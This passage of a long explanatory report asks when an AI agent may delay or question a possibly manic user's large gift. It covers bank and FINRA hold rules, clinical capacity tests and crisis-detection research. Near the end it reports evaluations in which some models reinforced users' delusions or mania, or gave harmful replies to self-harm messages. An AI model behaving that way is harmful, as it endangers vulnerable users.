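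While she waits, the money stays in her account and counts towards any interest, but she cannot spend it. If the delay makes her late with a bill, the bank must cover any interest or late fee, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. It does not have to compensate her for wider losses, such as those from a missed investment, even if the delay was a mistake.

Maya's gift does not meet the condition for a delay if the stranger is honest. The bank may see that she has never made such a payment before, but it has no grounds to suspect anyone else of fraud. Compulsory refunds do not help her either. They give banks a financial reason to look for criminals but not for mania, because a bank does not have to refund a gift that a customer later regrets.

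### Holds by American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit that regulates U.S. brokerage firms. Its rules would apply if Maya kept her $20,000 with a broker instead of a bank.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) explains that Rule 2165 lets a firm hold a withdrawal or trade if it reasonably believes someone is financially exploiting the customer. The customer must be at least 65, or an adult with a mental or physical impairment that leaves her unable to protect her own interests. The impairment can be temporary, so a manic episode could qualify.

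The first hold lasts 15 business days, and the firm can extend it to 25. If the firm has reported the matter to a state authority or a court and still believes someone is exploiting the customer, it can add another 30. The maximum is 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless a state agency asks for longer. Within two business days, the firm must notify the trusted contact and everyone authorized to use the account, but it can leave out anyone it suspects of involvement.

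A hold need not stop every payment. Under existing guidance, a firm may flag or restrict the whole account if it can still let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. If Maya paid her rent from the account, that payment could still go out. Only certain supervisory, compliance or legal staff may place a hold, and the firm's written procedures must list their job titles. An AI agent could alert these staff but could not place the hold itself.

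Rule 2165 permits holds but does not require them. Under its "safe harbor", a firm that meets the rule's conditions does not break certain other FINRA rules by delaying the order. American brokers seem to have more freedom to refuse orders than English banks. FINRA quotes federal securities staff as saying that no federal securities law or FINRA rule obliges a broker to accept an order if the broker considers the legal risks unacceptable. Some firms already rely on their contracts with customers to hold suspicious payments.

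FINRA wants to extend these powers. In January 2026 it proposed a new Rule 2166, which would allow a delay, or "speed bump", of up to five business days when fraud is suspected against any adult customer. FINRA (2026) formally submitted the changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission in August, with the delay doubled to ten business days. It also asked to raise the maximum hold under Rule 2165 from 55 to 145 business days, or nearly seven months. As of 1 December 2026, FINRA had not announced the adoption of either change in its *Notices*.

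The speed bump is meant to give a firm time to talk to the customer without the fraudster and change her mind. FINRA cites a 2018 experiment in which strong emotions, positive or negative, made people more inclined to buy falsely advertised goods. This supports a pause for customers whose excitement fades quickly, but it supports a ten-day pause less strongly in Maya's case, because a manic episode can last longer than that.

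Supporters of the longer hold say investigators need the time. Adult protective services, the local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, sometimes spend more than a year on financial cases. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, supports the increase to 145 days. Chris Iacovella, the head of another industry group, wanted firms to act on warning signs without imposing "months-long freezes" on investors who had done nothing wrong, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

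There is little evidence on how holds work. In a 2020 survey of firms, about 53% of respondents said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. About 59% said matters that ran past that point took 51 to 100 business days on average. FINRA infers that most matters end within the current limit but that a significant number do not. Because the survey counts firms rather than cases, it does not show what share of holds run long. It also does not show how many customers kept their money because of a hold. FINRA says it cannot estimate how much holds harm customers who miss opportunities or resent the interference.

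### A person to call

Rule 4512 requires brokers to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer of any age opens a personal account. The contact has no power over the account, but the firm can call them if it cannot reach the customer, suspects exploitation, or is concerned about the customer's health or possible loss of capacity.

In a 2024 survey of investors, 42% said they had authorized a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, while 53% said they had not. Among those without one, 81% did not recall being asked to name one, and 49% said they would be willing to. Many people might therefore accept the arrangement if firms asked more clearly. FINRA hopes that the more familiar term "emergency contact" will help, and that customers will find it easier to name one person for all their accounts at a firm. The survey did not measure how often firms call trusted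 contacts or whether the calls prevent losses.

The table compares how these rules would apply if Maya were manic and the stranger had done nothing wrong.

| Rule | What allows the bank or broker to act | Longest delay | Does it cover Maya's gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English duty to inquire about capacity | Reasonable grounds to believe that the customer lacks capacity | No fixed limit | Possibly, if the bank has evidence of her condition |
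| UK payment delay | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone else | End of the fourth business day | No |
| UK refunds | Fraud or dishonesty | None, since the payment has already gone | No |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer | 55 business days, unless an authority asks for longer | No |
| Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Reasonable belief that a third party is defrauding the customer | 10 business days | No |
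| FINRA Rule 4512 | Concern about exploitation, health or capacity | None, since it provides only for contact | Yes, if she has named someone |

The American rules leave an odd gap when a customer is impaired but nobody is exploiting her. A broker that noticed Maya seemed manic could call her sister, but it could not use Rule 2165 to hold the money while it waited for an answer. FINRA considered extending the rule to such customers but said it had not received enough comments on the question to decide.

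Such an extension calls for caution because staff who suspect only impairment have to judge the customer's state of mind, and they may mistake an eccentric gift for a sign of illness. When they suspect fraud, they can look for a false story or a suspicious account, and an outside agency may be able to investigate. The difference is limited, though, because under Rule 2165, firms already have to judge whether customers under 65 are impaired, and adult protective services investigate self-neglect as well as exploitation by others. Firms would still need a reliable way to tell whether a customer could make a particular decision.

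## How clinicians judge whether a person can make a decision

Doctors have long needed a way to judge whether patients can make their own decisions, because a patient's consent to treatment is valid only if she is able to give it. In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso drew four abilities from the legal standards of the time: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. The standard clinical approach is still based on these abilities.

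*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot ulcer. A surgeon recommends amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and would rather die than lose a leg. Her doctor of 15 years has noticed growing confusion over the past year, and she now seems depressed. To judge whether her refusal is valid, the doctor has to find out whether she can understand the facts and use them to decide. Neither a diagnosis nor the doctor's opinion of her choice is enough to settle the question.

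| Ability | What the person has to do | A question for the patient | A question for Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the basic facts | Can you tell me in your own words what the operation involves? | What happens to your savings if I send this? |
| Appreciation | See that the facts apply to her | What do you think will happen to you without it? | How will you pay your rent after that? |
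| Reasoning | Use the facts to compare the options | What makes refusing better than having the operation? | What makes sending it tonight better than sending it next week? |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision clearly | Have you decided what you want to do? | Do you want me to send it? |

Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. A patient who accurately repeats that untreated gangrene can kill, but insists that her own foot is only dirty, understands the information but does not appreciate that it applies to her. Reasoning concerns how she reaches her decision, not what she decides, because patients have the right to make choices that others find unreasonable. Expressing a choice is usually the easiest ability to show, though a patient who keeps reversing her decision may lack it.

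The standard tools define appreciation differently. According to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of these tools, some test whether the patient acknowledges her illness, others test whether she can anticipate the consequences of her decision, and several do both. Maya might fail the first kind of test and pass the second, because she can predict that her account will be empty while denying that she is ill.

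### The test in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a similar test. It covers financial as well as medical decisions, so it would apply to Maya's gift if she lived there. A person is presumed to have capacity, and anyone who doubts this has to show otherwise. Others would have to take all practicable steps to help Maya decide before treating her as unable to, and they could not treat her as unable merely because her decision was unwise.

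The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Maya lacks capacity for the gift if, when she gives the order, an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Being unable to do any one of these is enough. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or not deciding. Under the Act, she needs to retain the information only briefly, and she counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation in simple language.

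Under the Act, the inability has to come from an impairment, so Maya meets the test for lacking capacity on only some of her nights. She doesn't meet it if she believes a liar or obeys a threat, however badly she needs help.

The drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but the courts rely on the idea. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, a content analysis of judgments under the Act, found that the largest category of reasons concerned the ability to apply information to oneself. A judge can treat this ability as part of "use or weigh", because a person who thinks a fact does not apply to her will give it no weight.

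The presumption of capacity also affects when to start asking questions. An AI agent that asked every user the four questions before every payment would hardly be presuming capacity. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, calls examining everyone, with or without a reason for doubt, "paternalistic in the extreme". But *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* reports a worry that professionals can also use the presumption as an excuse to avoid an assessment that somebody needs. A draft code of practice for the Act addresses both concerns by distinguishing "considering" a person's capacity from "assessing" it. Staff may wonder whether Maya can make this decision, and look for reasons to assess her capacity, without yet treating her as someone who might lack it.

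If she does lack capacity, whoever decides for her must consider whether and when she is likely to regain it, and most gifts can be postponed until then.

### A higher bar for higher stakes

Appelbaum thinks the woman with gangrene is competent if she has all four abilities, but he would require her to perform relatively well on them because her choice may kill her. On this sliding scale, the test becomes stricter as the likely harm grows. An English court stated the rule in a case about refusing treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Feinberg's standard for a voluntary choice also rises with the stakes.

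The usual argument for the sliding scale is that an assessor can make two mistakes, letting someone who is unable to decide come to harm or overruling someone who is able to decide. The first mistake gets worse as the stakes rise, so the assessor should guard against it more carefully. A single standard for every decision would probably be too low for an amputation or too high for buying groceries.

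The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that, under the scale, a person can be judged able to accept a treatment but unable to refuse it. Suppose that an operation is safe and that going without it is deadly. The standard for accepting the operation is then low and the standard for refusing it is high, so a patient whose abilities fall between the two can validly accept it but not refuse it. Her abilities and the facts she has are the same in both cases, so her right to decide seems to depend on whether she agrees with her doctor.

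Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications on the question in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* and found that defenders of the scale have given conflicting answers. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accepted the odd result as an implication of their view. Brock later argued that accepting and refusing are separate decisions, which a patient reaches by different reasoning. Others argue that a doctor has more reason to check a patient's capacity when she refuses a safe and lifesaving operation than when she agrees to it, but that whatever the doctor then finds applies to both answers.

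Den Hartogh develops this last reply furthest. If others respect your decision only when they think it correct, you have no authority over it, so Wicclair is right that the same finding must apply whether you say yes or no. But the stakes can still matter, because they are part of the choice. A patient may be well enough to choose among three tolerable treatments but not once the options include a fourth that could ruin her. In Maya's case, if she cannot decide tonight whether to give away her savings, she cannot authoritatively decide to keep them either, though nobody notices because the money stays where it is.

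Another way to avoid the objection is to keep the bar fixed but, when the stakes are high, ask for more evidence that the person has cleared it. Of the publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 endorsed raising the bar, 12 endorsed only asking for more evidence, and 7 endorsed neither. The two approaches could differ a good deal for an AI agent, although some writers doubt that they differ in practice. If the agent needs more evidence about Maya, she or someone who knows her may be able to supply it, whereas a higher bar might exclude her however much evidence they supplied.

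*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists who work in general hospitals, includes a case in which the level of risk may have affected the result. An assessor decided that a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The lower risk may not explain the whole change, because two different people assessed her. But if the second finding depended on the new facts about food, it was partly a judgment about how much danger to allow.

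Den Hartogh concedes that a variable standard tends to conceal paternalism, much as Pope complained about Feinberg's "voluntary enough", and he thinks assessors should weigh harm, autonomy and ability openly. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, go further and would replace the concept, because a single verdict of "has capacity" or "lacks capacity" obscures the ethical reasons behind it. This criticism is a strong one for software, because a log that reads only "capacity: no" would leave Maya nothing to dispute the next morning. She could dispute each detail if the log recorded the amount, the hour and her answers.

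### How often doctors miss incapacity

The best-known figures come from *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011), a review that covered 43 prospective studies and excluded people with severe mental illness. About 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity for a treatment decision, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. Doctors recognized only 42% of the patients who lacked it. The 42% figure is based on eight studies, according to *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, which adds that doctors may have missed the problem or been reluctant to diagnose it.

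When doctors judged that a patient lacked capacity, they were usually right. The review gives a likelihood ratio of 7.9, meaning that doctors were 7.9 times as likely to make this judgment about a patient who lacked capacity as about one who had it. Together, the averages suggest that about 26 of every 100 medical inpatients lack capacity, and that doctors recognize about 11 of them and miss 15. Doctors also wrongly judge about 4 of the other 74 to lack capacity.

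With the same skill, doctors' findings of incapacity would be much less reliable among people who are mostly well. Of 1,000 healthy older people, 28 would lack capacity. Doctors would identify 12 of them and wrongly judge that about 52 others lacked capacity. Most of an AI agent's users resemble these healthy people more than the first group.

Estimates of how many psychiatric patients lack the capacity to make treatment decisions vary widely. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies that found a median of 29%. *Conceptualising Lived Experience in Mental Health Research* cites another review, of 35 studies, that put the share at 45%. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of past hospital records, found that patients lacked capacity in 63.6% of the admissions with a recorded assessment, and in 69% of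 those for bipolar disorder. But staff had recorded an assessment for only 11.8% of the bipolar admissions, and they probably chose patients whose capacity they already doubted. Even at the highest of these averages, a large share of psychiatric inpatients can decide about their own treatment.

Doctors who rely on their general impression also disagree with one another. Researchers showed five physicians videotapes of capacity assessments and asked them to rate the patients. The physicians' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.14. It rose to 0.46 when physicians received specific legal standards to apply, a large improvement, but their ratings were still far from consistent.

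Structured interviews do better. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) takes about 20 minutes, uses the facts of the patient's own case and gives a score for each of the four abilities. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three consultant psychiatrists used the tool with 39 inpatients, and their scores agreed almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.96 to 1. But high agreement on scores does not make the final judgment correct, because the MacCAT-T has no pass mark and the assessor still has to decide how much ability is enough. Appelbaum, who discloses that he receives fees from sales of the MacCAT-T manual, acknowledges that different tools identify different patients as impaired and that there is no clear standard for telling which is right.

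Sessums and her co-authors prefer the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which is free and comes with training. Its likelihood ratio for a finding of incapacity is 8.5, hardly better than the 7.9 for unaided doctors, but the review's figures imply that it catches about four in five patients who lack capacity, roughly twice as many as doctors do without it. Asking everyone the same questions seems to help mainly because it makes doctors check for incapacity where they otherwise would not.

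### People whom the four questions fit badly

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a study in which clinical interviews and structured assessments found impaired capacity for treatment decisions in 97% of people admitted to hospital with mania. Patients often regained capacity in about a month. Loss of capacity went with loss of insight and appreciation. One man who had been admitted about twenty times recalled that in mania "everything seems so real you think that you are well". General medical patients who lack capacity more usually lose cognitive abilities such as following and remembering information. A patient with mania may therefore be quick, articulate and well informed but still lack capacity.

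His mood and opinions could also change during an episode, and at times he seemed to gain insight. Gergel and Owen warn against mistaking this for recovery. If Maya suddenly sounds sensible at 3.20 a.m., she may sound different again twenty minutes later.

We cannot assume the 97% figure applies to Maya, who is at home and may have a milder episode. The figure also concerns treatment, and whether someone has capacity for one decision is weak evidence of whether they have it for another. Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, reported that inpatients with psychosis can have capacity to decide about treatment but not about taking part in research, or the reverse. Evidence about financial decisions is scarce. *Financial Capacity Assessment in Female Euthymic Bipolar Patients*, which studied women whose mood was stable, noted that there were still no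 data on how mood affects objectively measured financial capacity in bipolar disorder. Skill with a banking app would not show that Maya has capacity, because she can carry out the transfer flawlessly without appreciating what it will do to her.

Her values are harder to assess, because tonight she may sincerely care more about generosity than about security. Den Hartogh notes an unresolved dispute over whether an assessor should start from a person's present priorities or ask how well they fit that person's longer-held values. The gift looks reasonable if the assessor starts from tonight's priorities. Judging it by her longer-held values would help protect her from a decision driven by mania, but it could also count against her if she has had a real change of heart.

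Depression impairs capacity less often than schizophrenia does. Appelbaum reports that 20 to 25% of patients admitted with depression had trouble with at least one of the abilities, compared with roughly half of those admitted with acute schizophrenia, and that milder depression may not impair capacity at all. The patients who are difficult to assess can state every fact and compare every option, but cannot believe that anything good could still happen to them. That belief may be a failure of appreciation or an accurate view of a hard life, and an assessor can't tell which from the four questions.

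The difficulty of judging capacity becomes urgent when a person is suicidal. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025), in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, caution that patients who are alert and know where they are may still have significantly impaired capacity. *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) bases its conclusion on MacCAT-T assessments of 60 people in a depressive episode, 33 of whom had attempted suicide. But a group finding does not establish that every suicidal patient lacks capacity, and some people in crisis reason clearly.

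Clinicians disagree about whether force is justified then. *Suicide risk assessment* describes an approach, proposed by Large and Ryan, in which coercion is justified only when a patient lacks capacity, however high the estimated risk. By contrast, guidance for ambulance crews, described in *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, allows suicidal thoughts to trigger an "emergency exception" to a patient's right to refuse help even if she has capacity. Neither side needs a finding of incapacity before staying with Maya, offering to connect her with someone who can help, or asking her directly whether she is thinking of ending her life.

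Some people can reason well in an interview but struggle to do so in everyday life. After surgery on both frontal lobes, an accountant known as EVR kept an IQ of over 130 and scored well on tests of planning and control, but he could no longer do his job, and simple tasks took him hours. British writers have called this the frontal lobe paradox and urged assessors under the Mental Capacity Act to look beyond what a person says. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found only 28 relevant documents. Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position articles, which relied on a few case studies from 1936 to 1986.

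*Between sexual autonomy and protection* (McSherry, 2026) examines *A Local Authority v ZX*, an English case about an 18-year-old with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a history of sexually harmful behaviour. The first judge ruled that ZX lacked capacity for sexual relations, reasoning that his impulsivity would stop him using what he knew about consent "in the moment", whatever he could explain in an assessment. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling because the judge had not shown that the disorder caused an inability to decide, and ZX's conduct was also consistent with understanding the need for consent and choosing to ignore it.

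After new assessments, the court found that ZX did have capacity for sexual relations but lacked it for contact with other people, partly because he could not weigh the risks in the moment. McSherry finds these conclusions hard to reconcile, since the two decisions draw on much of the same information. She thinks courts should examine closely related decisions together, without returning to judging the whole person. An AI agent that assessed Maya's transfer and her resignation separately could reach an equally strange result, because the best reason to worry about her losing her savings is that she would also lose her salary.

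### The disability-rights objection

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide the support they need to exercise it. Many disability advocates conclude that the law should replace substituted decisions, which someone else makes for a person, with supported decisions, which the person makes with help. Gergel and Owen note that a 2014 interpretation of the convention rejects judgments of incapacity entirely.

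Advocates can point to the wording of the Mental Capacity Act, under which a person can fail the test only if she has an impairment of mind or brain. If the night worker gives away her savings on a whim, no court will ask whether she weighed the information, but people will ask Maya because she has a diagnosis. The low agreement between unaided physicians strengthens the complaint, since a person can lose control of a decision based on a judgment that the next doctor might not share. A finding of incapacity can also have lasting effects on her. *Conceptualising Lived Experience in Mental Health Research* quotes the legal scholar Lucy Series, who writes that capacity law carries "the paternalistic stigma of protecting vulnerable incompetent populations".

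Defenders of capacity law reply first that the objection confuses legal capacity with the ability to make a particular decision. Gergel and Owen define legal capacity as a person's standing to hold rights equally with others, which never fluctuates, even when the person's ability to make a decision does. On their account, Maya keeps all her rights in a manic episode, including the right to have others take seriously what she wanted when she was well. They argue that the law, in the name of protecting people with bipolar disorder, currently denies them the chance to protect themselves.

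They also doubt that support is always enough without the idea of capacity. A friend who helps Maya carry out her wishes at 3 a.m. helps her lose her savings. To hold out instead for what she wanted in the spring, the friend needs a reason to put those wishes ahead of tonight's. The idea of capacity provides one, and without it the friend would have to find another.

*The combined supported decision making model* proposes a model meant to satisfy both sides. Clinicians first help the patient make the decision, and assess her capacity only if concrete signs remain that she cannot make it. The assessment is structured, covers the four abilities, and is done by people with brief training. The model formally adds little to the Mental Capacity Act, which already requires help first, but it makes support a stage that clinicians have to complete. Anyone who rejects findings of incapacity on principle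 will still object, but otherwise the order makes sense, because a plain explanation, a night's sleep or a phone call with a trusted friend may make an assessment unnecessary. Appelbaum likewise recommends bringing in a trusted confidant when fear or anxiety stops a patient from taking in the facts.

### Asking Maya about the transfer

Suppose Maya's AI agent has some reason for doubt and asks her about the $20,000 before sending it. She replies at once that she knows it is all her savings and that she can't get it back. The agent asks how she will pay her rent, since she is also resigning. She writes that money has started flowing towards her this week and that the gift will return ten times over by Friday.

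The agent asks the user why she wants to send money to this man, and why tonight. She says he left a comment under a video and she knew from the first three words that he was the one. When the agent asks what she would lose by waiting until noon, she says that noon is for people who are afraid. Then she tells it, for the fourth time, to send the money.

| Ability | What her answers show | What the text cannot show |
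|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She knows the amount and that the loss is permanent | Whether she is repeating words from the agent's own warning |
| Appreciation | She expects the money back, with no grounds for it, and sees no threat to her rent | Whether this is a delusion, a religious conviction or a joke |
| Reasoning | She gives reasons but never compares sending now with waiting | Whether she has thought about the gift for months and is too impatient to explain |
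| Expressing a choice | She is clear and consistent | Whether the choice is hers or someone beside her is dictating it |

Her answers raise serious doubt about appreciation and some doubt about reasoning. A yes-or-no confirmation prompt would have tested only her ability to express a choice, which mania has not impaired.

The night worker would answer differently. She might write that she has two months' pay in another account, that a friend has offered her work, and that the man's daughter has her operation on Thursday. Those answers would pass, and the agent should then send the money even if it thinks the gift is foolish. But Maya could write the same words while manic, and the agent might have no way to check whether the friend or the job exists. She could also learn from the questions which answers will get the money sent, and a man threatening her could dictate answers that pass.

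A clinician in the same room would hear how fast Maya talks, see whether she can sit still and notice who came with her. Appelbaum advises asking relatives or nurses what they have seen and, when time allows, assessing a person on at least two occasions before concluding that she is not competent. An AI agent can easily repeat its questions at noon, but it can call Maya's sister only if Maya has agreed, and she is unlikely to agree at 3 a.m.

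## Recognising crisis or impairment from text and behaviour

An AI agent needs some reason to doubt Maya before it asks her the four questions about her transfer. It has only her words, her orders, the times she sends them, and any record it keeps of earlier weeks. All of these can point to a crisis or an impairment, but they also have ordinary explanations.

| Sign | What the agent observes tonight | An innocent explanation |
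|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | She writes that she hasn't slept for three days and that nothing can hurt her | A joke, a song lyric or dialogue for a story |
| Change from her usual pattern | Fifty messages, when she normally sends five | A new romance, or a new project |
| Hour | 3 a.m. | A night shift, a baby or a trip abroad |
| Speed | Orders seconds apart | A deadline, or long practice with the app |
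| Run of irreversible acts | She gives away her savings and then resigns | Emigration, or escape from a violent partner |

An explicit statement is usually the best evidence. In 2025 OpenAI said it would improve ChatGPT's detection of distress, for instance when users say they feel invincible after going without sleep, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The combination suggests mania because few people feel invincible after three nights awake, though new parents go without sleep and people who have just passed an exam can feel invincible.

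People in danger may not say so plainly. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied real conversations with a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours that stood for thoughts of self-harm and for how close they were to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in the code, a separate safety classifier missed it. The chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

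The hour at which a user writes is weak evidence of their mental state. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. About a quarter of the participants had such symptoms, so knowing that a conversation took place at night raises the chance that it came from one of them only to about a third. Shift work, caring for someone and insomnia could all explain the difference.

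The agent learns more from a change in Maya's usual pattern, because it is comparing her with herself. An agent that knew the night worker's schedule would ignore the late hour of the messages. But the agent needs a record from a time when Maya was well. If she had installed it during an episode, it would treat fifty messages a night as normal and her recovery as the change.

Several irreversible acts in a row mainly indicate how much is at stake, but two unrelated ones in a single night also suggest a common cause. Maya could be manic, settling her affairs in a crisis, or leaving a violent partner, and the agent needs to consider what she says to tell which.

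### Signs spread over several tools

Tonight the bank receives a payment and the mail service receives a resignation. Many people make large payments or resign, and neither company knows about the other order or has read the fifty messages. A check inside the agent misses the same context if it judges each tool call alone.

Chatbots have a similar problem when signs of danger appear in separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it would not help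 an agent connect Maya's excited messages with her transfer.

AI agents may be especially likely to miss such connections. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for several older ones. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes, and nearly everything an AI agent does is a practical task. If Maya were in crisis and asked for a courteous resignation letter with notes for her successor, the agent could write it well without considering why she wanted it.

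When the agent combines signs, it also risks counting one fact several times. Suppose a late hour, rapid orders and a burst of messages are each five times as common among manic users as among others. If the three signs were independent, the combination would be 125 times as common. But the night worker's hurried lunch break accounts for all three.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the best-known estimates. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

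OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 rates still hold, roughly 1.5 million of them show signs of suicidal planning each week, and 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

Later research shows how much such figures depend on definitions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The share that counted as mental health conversations was 0.21% when the definition required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. In a validation sample, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated conversations (a specificity of 95%). That error rate would produce a figure close to 4.90%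 even if nobody had mentioned mental health, so the larger estimate could include many mistakes.

Experts also disagree about these conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists who graded more than 1,800 model responses for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They were grading the replies, so their agreement on whether a user was in crisis could be higher or lower.

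### An early benchmark

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) measured that kind of agreement in *Between Help and Harm*. They defined six categories of crisis: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety or panic, thoughts of hurting others, distress over drugs or alcohol (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. They gathered about 239,000 user messages from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. They drew 206 of these for experts to label and 2,046 for the main test.

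The four experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55. When one of them labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. Labels from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, matched the experts' labels slightly more closely than the experts' labels matched one another, so the researchers used the model to label the main test set. It was a reasonable substitute for one more expert, but a detector's measured accuracy is less meaningful when experts disagree about the right labels.

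Five models then replied to the messages, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

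The most important failures don't show up in the averages. Grok 4 Fast ranked third on average but gave a harmful reply to more than one in six messages about self-harm.

These scores are now mainly a baseline, because developers have since released much stronger models. The test also fits Maya's case poorly. It has no category for mania or psychosis, and the nearest one, risk-taking, contained only 19 messages. The models received each message without any history. About 40% of the test messages involved a crisis. OpenAI's estimates suggest that the share among ordinary users is hundreds of times smaller, although Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the test's share as mirroring real-world prevalence.

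### Newer tests of detection

Recent models can recognise some crises early. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes a simulated conversation with a suicidal teenage girl in which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first response. But tests like this are rare. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found only 73 queries about suicidal ideation in the health benchmarks it examined, 0.39% of all queries, and only nine of those came from benchmarks built around conversation.

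Small tests are also easy to misread. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) checked a crisis detector on 40 social media posts, ten of which were not crises. The detector raised no false alarms but missed about three of the 30 crises. Its precision for the "no crisis" label was 0.77, which means that about three of the 13 posts it gave that label were really crises. The paper nevertheless describes the detector as having a slight tendency to flag too much and calls this bias desirable.

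The most informative evidence comes from real users. Stamatis and colleagues randomly selected 600 of 20,000 conversations, and clinicians reviewed them without knowing which ones a language model acting as judge had flagged. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2%, but only six of its 11 alerts were correct. With so few cases, its true sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) could be as low as 54%. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI.

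Stamatis and colleagues also found that a more cautious setting produced many false alarms. They ran the judge four times on each conversation and at first sent a conversation to psychologists if it received even one flag and the safety classifier had missed it. The psychologists reviewed 276 conversations and found nothing in 231 of them. This workload was unsustainable, so the researchers raised the threshold to three flags out of four.

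Less dramatic conditions are much harder to detect from language. Sehgal and colleagues' best model for identifying people with depressive symptoms scored 0.591 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. About a third of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with a quarter of all participants. They concluded that this performance was too weak to justify silently screening people's private histories.

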